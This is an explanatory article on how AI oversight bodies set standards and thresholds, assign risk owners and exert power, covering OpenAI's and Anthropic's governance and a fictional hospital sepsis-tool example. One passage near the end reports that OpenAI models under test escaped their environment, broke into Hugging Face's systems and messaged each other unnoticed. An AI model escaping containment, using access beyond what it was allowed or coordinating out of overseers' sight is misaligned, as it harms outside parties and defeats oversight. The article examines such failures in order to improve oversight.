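# AI governing bodies: how oversight boards set standards, measure thresholds and ensure compliance

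## What an AI governing body is and what it does

An AI governing body is a group of people with a mandate to decide how an organisation may build or use artificial intelligence, and to check that the organisation follows those decisions. The organisation may be a developer such as OpenAI or Google, which builds AI models, or a deployer such as a hospital or an employer, which uses AI systems. Some governing bodies consist of the organisation's own staff. Others, such as regulators, are external and get their power from law. Schneider, Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses*, break corporate AI governance into six parts, three of which roughly describe the work of such a body: settling who makes decisions, writing policies and standards, and monitoring compliance.

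Estimates of how common these bodies are vary between surveys. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) compares three. In one, 55% of 1,808 respondents worldwide reported an AI board in 2024. In another, 39% of 670 respondents reported an AI governance committee in 2025. In the third, the share was 33% among 418 Australian respondents, but 90% among the 50 organisations that led on responsible AI. The surveys lean towards large enterprises, so the share across all businesses is probably much lower.

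### Five forms

The usual governing body inside a deployer is an internal review committee. Staff from several departments, such as legal, IT, risk and the unit that wants the tool, review proposed uses of AI and approve them, refuse them or escalate them to someone with more authority. At the drug company AstraZeneca, an AI Resolution Board reviews high-risk uses. Spink and Davis note that these committees tend to insist on a single intake process for every proposal, because they cannot review a system they have not been told about.

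A committee of the company's board of directors ranks above a review committee. Directors can replace senior executives, which no review committee can do. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, have agreed to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the end of January 2027. But directors are not closely involved in the company's daily work. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many of them serve part-time and rely on what management tells them.

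Some companies have given part of their oversight to an outside trust or board, whose rights come from a contract or the company's founding documents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. An outside body's power depends on the wording of those documents, which the company usually played a large part in writing.

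Competitors can also form an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers could report incidents to it. An industry body can spread good practices quickly, but a member that dislikes a rule can usually leave.

A company can escape a public authority such as the European Union's AI Office only by leaving the market that authority regulates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving the office their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer watches for and which protective measures each one triggers.

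Several bodies often oversee the same AI system. A model used in hospital software may have passed its developer's review, and the developer may also send documents about it to the AI Office. The hospital's own committee still has to decide whether nurses should use the software.

### The basic vocabulary

A standard is a written requirement specific enough that someone can check whether an organisation meets it, such as "a nurse must examine every patient the software flags". "Use AI responsibly" is a principle, because it is too vague to check. A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as an access limit, a filter or a human check.

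Risk tolerance is the stated limit on how much risk a body is willing to accept. Campos and colleagues recommend expressing it as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a certain chance per year of damage above a certain sum. The body can't measure such a risk directly, so it needs an indicator, which is a quantity it can measure instead, and a threshold, which is a preset level of the indicator at which a stated action must follow.

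Campos and colleagues connect these terms in one fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain a stated level of security to keep the risk of a $500 million loss below 1% a year. The score is the indicator, 60% is the threshold, the security is the control and the 1% limit is the tolerance. Because the tolerance limits real-world harm and the threshold is a test score, someone has to argue that one follows from the other. Campos and colleagues concede that this link is still hard to establish with numbers for AI.

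A risk owner is the named person who must keep a given risk within tolerance and answer for it. The definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* reproduces, includes both "accountability and authority", so a manager who is accountable for a system but has no power to switch it off does not own its risk. In a 2025 survey that Spink and Davis cite, 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of building responsible AI, but only 25% had clearly designated roles for it. An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of the work being examined. The auditor may come from outside the organisation or be an employee who reports to the directors rather than the managers.

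### The work as a loop

A governing body writes a standard, sets a threshold, measures, compares the result with the threshold, acts, revises, and then repeats the cycle. Engineers would recognise this as a control system, which *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) describes as a system whose actions depend on the state of the thing it regulates and also change that state. For example, a thermostat runs the heating according to the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature, and the heating then changes the room's temperature. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a guideline for any industry, follows much the same order, from setting criteria through assessment and treatment to monitoring and review.

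A fictional hospital group has bought an AI tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool checks each patient's pulse, temperature and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the pattern looks dangerous. Early treatment saves lives, so a missed case can be fatal. Too many false alarms are also harmful, because nurses learn to ignore the tool even when it is right. The group's AI committee has to oversee the tool and both of these risks.

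The committee starts with a standard that applies to every ward using the tool. Patients who develop sepsis must trigger an alert early enough for treatment to help, and a nurse must examine each patient the tool flags. Based on this standard, the members choose an indicator, which is the share of sepsis patients for whom no alert came in time. They agree how much harm from missed cases they will accept, set a threshold low enough to keep harm within that limit, and write down what must happen when a ward crosses it.

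The hospital's analysts regularly review the records of patients who had sepsis and count the cases the tool missed. The quality office compares the count with the threshold and reports whether each ward has exceeded it. Suppose one ward has. The medical director, who is the risk owner, returns that ward to manual screening, as the committee specified, and asks why the tool did badly there. The ward's laboratory results turn out to be reaching the tool hours late. The committee therefore revises its standard so that no ward may use the tool until its results arrive within a fixed time, and the cycle repeats under the improved standard.

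### What fails when a step is missing

When one step drops out the others tend to carry on, and for a while the whole thing still looks like governance.

A board without a standard relies on principles instead. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Google's principle "be socially beneficial", which a board might interpret as forbidding the release of an easily misused model. But the wording doesn't require that interpretation, and a board under pressure to approve a release could choose another.

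Developers are conspicuously weak at setting thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, and none reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer in that position still has a risk tolerance, but it is implicit in whatever controls the developer happens to choose, and outsiders cannot see it. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a meeting where people, including the managers who bought the tool, debate whether this month's number of missed cases is high.

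If nobody measures, the committee will have no record of a ward crossing the threshold, even when one has. Measuring once is not much better. Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests throughout training and after release, because later additions such as new software tools can make a finished model more capable. Hospitals face a similar problem because their patients and the vendor's software change.

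Comparison can fail when nobody is responsible for checking the figures in a monthly report against the limit. The team that runs the system may also do the comparison itself, which Spink and Davis describe as "marking our own homework". This is one reason for audits, in which someone from outside the process checks whether each step took place.

Stelling and colleagues found that most developers describe their actions with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for a step as serious as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. They allow that this may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled. Campos and colleagues are stricter and say that if a developer cannot bring a control up to the required level, it must put development on hold until it can. The stricter view seems right, at least in its logic, because a threshold that triggers only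 an option to act gives the governing body only information.

Governance frameworks can go out of date if nobody revises them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent frameworks contain mechanisms for change but do not specify what information should trigger them. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before it added a system to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The paper sees some benefit in this, since open-ended rules leave regulators room to respond, but that room is of little use to a regulator with outdated information. Revisions can also weaken a framework. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions of a framework without clear justification. When a developer publishes no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

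Another reason to revise indicators is that people, unlike a boiler controlled by a thermostat, change their behaviour in response to what is measured. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* describes ranked institutions that adapted their behaviour to the score. An indicator that tracked harm well in its first year may track it badly once everyone knows what the committee counts.

### A short history

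Technology companies began setting up AI ethics boards in the late 2010s. Microsoft's Aether committee advised the company's leadership. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a review committee that played a part in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Schuett and colleagues list duties for such boards that include advising directors, reviewing releases, interpreting principles and hearing whistleblowers. Most of these duties require judgement rather than measurement. Few boards could make binding decisions, although Meta's Oversight Board does so for content on Facebook and Instagram. Some boards did not last. Google shut down an external council in 2019, a week after announcing it.

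Developers started writing thresholds down in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks. Google DeepMind followed in 2024. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as giving real help with a cyberattack. According to Campos and colleagues, thirteen more developers agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own frameworks by the following February.

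Stelling and colleagues scored AI developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria. The median developer scored 18% and the best, Anthropic, 34%. A company that matched the strongest practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores should be read with caution because the criteria come from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the scoring, and draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to mature. The scores also reflect written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Immature science is a weaker excuse in this area than in the others, because other industries worked out such arrangements long ago.

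In 2025, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 introduced legal duties that let authorities hold developers to their safety frameworks. Companies that deploy AI also came under pressure from their own regulators. Australia's financial regulator reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 licensed firms in 2024. Spink and Davis report that it found the most mature firms had clear ownership of AI across the organisation, including a dedicated committee or council. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors and committees of the board of directors. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year, though Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

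## Membership, independence and the power to stop a system

A governing body's power to stop a system depends largely on choices made before it first met. Schuett and colleagues sort these choices into five groups: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They wrote about ethics boards at AI developers, but the same choices apply to a hospital's AI committee.

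### Five design choices

Reviewing releases is probably the board responsibility that reduces risk the most, because the developer can still fix or withhold the model at that point. Advising the directors helps only if they take risks seriously, since an ethics board usually can't force them to act. Helping with risk assessments could backfire. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may check less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes, and a part-time board may only have time for a sanity check. Reviewing the company's risk management is most useful where no internal audit team already does it. If staff trust the board, it can also hear from whistleblowers, such as an engineer who has found a severe flaw in a model that the research lead wants to release anyway.

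An external board is more independent than an internal one but knows less about the company. It is a separate legal entity, and the company can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. Its members don't depend on the company's managers for promotion, but they take longer to learn how the company works. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a board because it would weaken their control. Members of an internal board already know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband the board, and members who argue against a profitable product have little protection from reprisals. An essay in Lawfare proposes protecting internal overseers from removal, as American law has done for independent government agencies. The fictional hospital group's AI committee is internal. Its members know which wards get their laboratory results late, but some of them may report to the managers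 who bought the sepsis tool.

If a company keeps choosing a board's new members, it can change the board's direction over the years without overruling it, so Schuett and colleagues favour letting members choose their own successors. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of a decision a member made. A board's size matters less than who appoints its members, although one member's conflict of interest weighs more on a small board. Members' limited time is a harder problem, because none of the external boards in their paper seemed to require full-time work, and one held only two official meetings a year. A member with that schedule can comment on a policy but can hardly examine a model before release. Full-time members would understand the company better, but they are expensive and hard to find,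 because most qualified people already have jobs.

Voting and meeting rules affect whether a board can act in an emergency. Requiring a two-thirds majority or a high quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote) makes inaction more likely. If only the company can call a special meeting, the board can't respond to a danger the company would rather not discuss. The board's power also depends on whether its decisions bind the company. Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions reduce risk more, but point out that even these can't physically stop a release. The worst legal consequence for a company that ignores its external board is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company might accept. A board without binding powers has to rely on publicity, resignations, or pressure from employees and shareholders.

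The board's resources are money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its board directly can use the payments to pressure it, so indirect funding is safer. Outside experts help a board that lacks time or specialist knowledge, but if the company has already hired an auditor, a second opinion may cost a lot and add little.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to build an external board with binding powers. Schuett and colleagues describe how its funding worked in 2023. Meta paid money into a trust several years in advance, the trust funded a separate company, and that company contracted with the board's members. The annual budget was $20 million. Members served part-time for three-year terms, which the board could renew twice. Meta could not quickly cut off the money after a ruling it disliked, but it did appoint the trustees.

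The board's powers are narrow relative to its budget. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations, such as rewriting a policy, are advisory. Meta must respond to them publicly but may decline them, so it keeps control over the rules that decide millions of cases.

Meta's Oversight Board is now a reference point for AI oversight. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws on experience as a board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues that overseers must be representative and independent, and that their independence must include the power to make decisions. Meta's board has that power over posts but not over policy.

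The funding arrangement would transfer easily to an AI developer, but the case rulings would not. The board can read a disputed post for itself, and Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed. But an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its model's dangers, and it can't recall the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once it has published them. An AI board therefore needs to act before release, when its decision could cost the company far more than restoring a post does.

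### A release decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's release procedure has such a step. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and appoints its directors.

OpenAI staff send one report on their test results and another on the planned controls to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how much risk would remain with the controls in place, and then recommends what to do. Stelling and colleagues gave this arrangement the highest score for an advisory committee among the twelve developers they assessed, although they noted that OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate makes the decision.

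The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board gets much of its present authority from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The attorney general, who supervises charities in California, agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 on the basis of the promises in this document. These promises allow the committee to require further controls, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. They also include a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

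Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September that the company had not updated its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025. The framework therefore did not reflect the restructuring or the power to halt releases that the attorneys general had negotiated. OpenAI had promised an update in August 2026, and Stokel-Walker was still describing the same chain of decisions under the framework in November. In May 2026, OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU laws. OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks this second framework, but the document does not give the Safety Advisory Group the responsibilities it has under the first. The group's advisory role therefore has weaker legal backing than the committee's power to halt a release.

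The committee has used its authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more data had delayed a release in practice, and there had been no pushback. This testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than any charter, although the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. According to a critical essay in Just Security, the committee's decisions are not public at all, and its existence did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution.

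The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. For most of the year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain noted that two new directors who joined both boards also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. One of the conditions set by Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, was that at least two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which appears to satisfy this condition. Most of the nonprofit's directors still have to switch between their roles on the two boards,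 and OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" and so fall under the stricter rule.

### A release decision at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of such a corporation to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore added a trust with five seats, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In October 2026, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and one seat was vacant.

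According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public in November, the trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that this share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, public shareholders can't outvote the founders, which protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases but not from founders who do.

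The trust's majority is also less solid than four out of seven sounds. In early October 2026, before the share sale, one of its four seats on the board was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explained that the chief executive could break a tie. If the three directors chosen by the trust had voted against the other three, the deciding vote would have gone to Dario Amodei, who runs the company the trust is meant to keep in check. The trust kept its four seats after the share sale, but one of them requires an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees support them.

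An older worry concerns the trust's founding agreement, which is not public, as loops notes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* says such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if nobody who wrote it intended that. This worry is hard to dismiss while outsiders can't read the agreement.

None of these rights includes a vote on whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues describe the release procedure in version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff reported on the model's capabilities and controls, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release it. The directors and the trust received the supporting reports before release, but only after the decision had been made. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which dropped the company's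 commitment to pause whether or not its competitors did. The share filing did not settle who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that there seemed to be no explicit mandate to leave such decisions to the board.

The trust can therefore stop a release only indirectly, by choosing directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive. This gives it considerable power over several years, but is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. OpenAI's committee is better placed to do that because it can halt a model directly.

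### Formal power and usable power

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, the most drastic power a board has. On November 17, 2023, they used it to dismiss Sam Altman, who they said had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

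Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight. A board with evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more support. But the episode does show that a legal right gives a board little power when the company can't function without people who reject the board's decision. Schuett and colleagues had listed employees' threats to leave among the ways to make a company follow its ethics board, especially where talent is scarce, but OpenAI's employees used that threat against the board.

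A smaller power may be easier to use. The committee's two requests for delays apparently met no resistance, perhaps because a delay meant losing some time and money, whereas losing a chief executive and much of the staff could have destroyed the company. Two requests are not much evidence, and the committee may never have asked for anything the company was determined to refuse.

Anthropic's recent delay to a training run is a different case because the decision came from the chief executive. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, and the delay was at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic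 would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The delay is good evidence that a chief executive who wants to slow down can do so, even just after selling shares to the public, but it is no evidence that the trust or the directors could make an unwilling one do so.

### How many developers provide for a board committee

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in having such bodies. The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues also examined whether developers' safety frameworks provide for oversight by directors. The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

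The study reports that a board-level risk committee has oversight at only three of the twelve developers, though on a strict reading the number is two. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%. Anthropic, the third, scored 25% because its directors approve the safety policy and receive reports on models, but the study also says that the company lacks a designated risk committee. The other nine developers scored 10% or less. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside the board of directors.

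By contrast, ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Developers appear more willing to describe how they approve a model than to name someone who could block it.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. The study assessed Anthropic's old policy rather than version 3. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance. The count of committees may also soon be out of date if the companies that signed the September 2026 accord set up theirs.

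### What the law requires of directors

Directors have some duty to pay attention to risk even if no framework mentions it. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely determine what that duty is. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, the state's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for informing them whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors can breach this duty either by failing to set up any such system or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information it provides.

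For years, shareholders almost never won these cases, because they had to show bad faith rather than carelessness. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could at least get past the first stage. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

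This reasoning might also apply to AI. Model safety is about as central to an AI developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell, so a board that never discussed it would be taking a legal risk. The argument is weaker for a company that only uses AI. A hospital group's directors clearly need a system for monitoring patient safety, but a court would be unlikely to expect a separate one for each piece of software.

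Directors' duty of oversight has mostly concerned compliance with the law, and Delaware's courts have been reluctant to punish directors for misjudging ordinary business risks. For a long time, few laws covered AI risks, so most of them fell outside the duty. California's SB 53 has changed this for large developers. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Directors who never ask whether the company is following its framework may now be neglecting a legal obligation rather than a voluntary promise.

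But the duty only requires directors to pay attention. A board that receives a report on a dangerous model, discusses it and approves the release has very probably met it, even if the decision turns out badly. Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people the model harmed. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General is stricter in one important way, because it restricts what directors may consider when deciding.

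### Can outsiders know enough to say no?

A common objection to independent boards is that they don't know enough to overrule managers. The managers chose the tests, saw the results and wrote the reports. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can mislead a board, intentionally or not, by leaving out bad results, sending information late or burying the important part in a long document. A board can talk to employees directly, but that takes time, and whistleblowers' accounts may be too negative just as managers' accounts may be too positive. Schuett and colleagues recommend comparing several sources.

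Supporters of independent boards reply that a board can have rights to information, staff and money. OpenAI's memorandum is a good test because it grants such extensive rights. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the safety information that the directors receive. The company must provide the nonprofit with the staff, research access and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

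It is unclear whether the nonprofit has made much use of these rights. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to give out grants. Unless it has oversight staff whom OpenAI hasn't mentioned, the committee's members are trying to supervise one of the world's leading AI developers part-time and largely by themselves.

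The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a US government body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Its chair is the only member who works full-time. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* reports that vacancies often prevented the board from operating. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. It had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments since its creation.

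More staff would not have solved every problem at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain's account suggests that OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening. In May, a team noticed that supposedly isolated AI agents were sending each other messages, but did not realise what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI then took a week after the attack to realise that its models were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier incidents. A right to see whatever managers see is of limited use when the managers have misunderstood it, so the committee would also have needed people who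 could examine the raw records themselves.

The objection is weaker for releases, because a board with an approval right can say no without knowing more than the managers. It only has to remain unconvinced, and the managers have to produce the evidence if they want to release the model. This seems to be what happened when the committee's requests for more data held up releases. The Hugging Face attack, however, grew out of a test, long before anyone had to ask for permission to release the models. The committee's mandate also covers development, but during a test there may be no point at which work has to stop until the committee agrees. Unless the company creates such points, the committee can intervene only if someone tells it that something is wrong.

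## Who owns the risk: dividing responsibility between teams, checkers and directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but employees do the daily work of training the model, maintaining its filters and deciding whether to report a strange test result. The committee meets occasionally and hears about most of this work late. A governing body therefore can't own the risks it oversees, because it can't keep them within a limit from week to week.

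A governing body that owned a risk would also be judging its own work whenever it checked that risk, and its members could blame one another if something went wrong. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that senior bankers had avoided blame for serious failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

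The governing body is still accountable for mistakes in its oversight, such as setting a foolish limit, accepting a risk owner who can't do the job or not noticing that reports have stopped.

### What a risk owner needs

In the fictional hospital group, the medical director owns the risk that the sepsis tool misses a case. The risk is defined as "missed sepsis cases on wards that use the tool" because the director can count those, whereas "AI risk" in general is too broad for anyone to manage. False alarms are a separate risk that might belong to the chief nurse, whose staff have to answer the alerts. Making the tool more sensitive would reduce missed cases but increase false alarms, so the AI committee has to settle the trade-off between the two owners' risks.

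The medical director also needs the authority to return a ward to manual screening without asking the manager who bought the tool. Manual screening takes up nurses' time, so this authority is hard to use without a budget to pay for it. Because no tool catches every case, the director also needs a limit on missed cases to judge whether a month's results are acceptable.

In return, the medical director, as owner, must tell the committee when a ward crosses the threshold and when the count itself looks unreliable. The second duty is easier to neglect because the figures may look fine.

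An organisation can easily name someone as the owner of a risk without giving them control over it. At an AI developer, often no single manager controls everything that affects a risk. One team trains the model, another releases it and a third protects its weights from theft. The owner of the risk that criminals use the model for cyberattacks must either be senior enough to direct all three teams or divide the risk into parts, each with its own owner.

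### The three lines model

Many companies divide this work according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, promoted it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020, dropping "of defense" from the name.

The first line is the people whose work creates the risk. They own that risk, so they build, run and repair the controls. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk, compliance and security. They advise and monitor the operational teams and challenge their judgements, but they still work for the company's managers. The third line, internal audit, examines whether both groups are doing their jobs and reports to the directors so that managers can't suppress its findings. The directors oversee all three lines and set the risk tolerance. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of the three lines, though directors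 may use their work.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies the three lines model to AI developers. Research and product teams form the first line. If an AI model might help criminals write malicious software, these teams test it, add a filter and test it again. Risk specialists, the second line, then ask whether the tests were hard enough and whether the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance. Months later, an internal auditor, the third line, might check that a few of those tests took place as described and look for evidence that the specialists ever raised objections.

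Schuett expects the model to help in three ways. Listing who covers which risk shows which risks nobody covers. Checking controls makes it more likely that someone will notice one that doesn't work. Directors also learn about the company's risks from people who don't depend on its managers, which partly addresses the concern that a board knows only what managers tell it.

In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett acknowledges the limits of the third line. Audits slow work down, and senior managers can capture the audit team. Auditors must also be able to recognise bad practices, which is harder in AI than in accounting because AI developers have few settled practices to compare a company with.

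The hospital group could divide responsibility for missed sepsis cases as follows.

| Role | Who | Task | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the risk | Medical director | Keeps missed cases within the limit and returns a ward to manual screening when it crosses the threshold | Chief executive and AI committee |
| Checks | Quality office | Compares each ward's missed cases with the threshold | AI committee |
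| Audits | Internal audit team | Re-examines a sample of patient records to see whether the count is right and the required action followed | Directors |
| Decides | AI committee | Sets the standard and the threshold, and escalates to the directors if the limit no longer seems achievable | Directors |

The quality office should not report to the medical director, who could then make its figures look better. A small hospital without its own audit team could hire one or borrow staff from another hospital.

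### Criticisms of the model

People's jobs often straddle the lines, even when the lines are clear on paper. Safety researchers at an AI developer may build a safeguard and then advise on whether it is good enough, which puts them in both the first and second lines. The Parliamentary Commission found that banks' lines had blurred in this way, and that risk and compliance staff lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in the revenue. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) add that these staff often lacked the expertise to do so as well. They propose treating outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth line that works closely with internal audit.

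In its 2020 revision, the institute partly accepts the point about blurring. It allows an organisation to combine operational and specialist roles but requires internal audit to stay independent of management. That requirement seems sensible. A safety researcher who knows a model well is useful in both roles, provided someone else later examines the result.

A more mundane complaint is that separate checks duplicate work. An engineer may have to explain the same filter to a risk specialist, an internal auditor and an outside auditor in the same month. The usual remedy is to share evidence, so that auditors can rely on the specialists' tests after repeating a sample of them. However, any mistakes the sample didn't reveal will then carry over into the audit.

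The most serious criticism is that directors can take false comfort from the model. JPMorgan Chase had risk managers, limits and auditors, yet in 2012 it lost about $6 billion on trades by a unit in London. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the unit breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

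Defenders of the model can fairly reply that the lines worked in London, since the bank's own figures showed the breaches and managers failed to act on them. But this concedes that the lines can work without making managers act. At a successful AI developer, as at a bank, the people who build the products are likely to have more status than the people who check them. In such a company, a chart of the three lines helps to find gaps in coverage, but it is poor evidence that anyone is safe.

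### What happened at banks with stronger risk management

Few studies test the three lines model directly, but Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested something close to its second line. They built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 large US bank holding companies. The index covered whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the directors' risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had experience in finance.

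Pay is one of the few signs of status that outsiders can measure, and the Parliamentary Commission had complained about a lack of status.

Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average loss on a company's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also linked to lower tail risk the next year. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) similarly found that banks' share returns during the crisis were better where the chief risk officer reported to the directors rather than to the chief executive.

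These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that strong risk managers prevented losses, because cautious banks may both hire powerful risk officers and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to reduce this problem, but they could not eliminate it because risk officers weren't assigned to banks at random.

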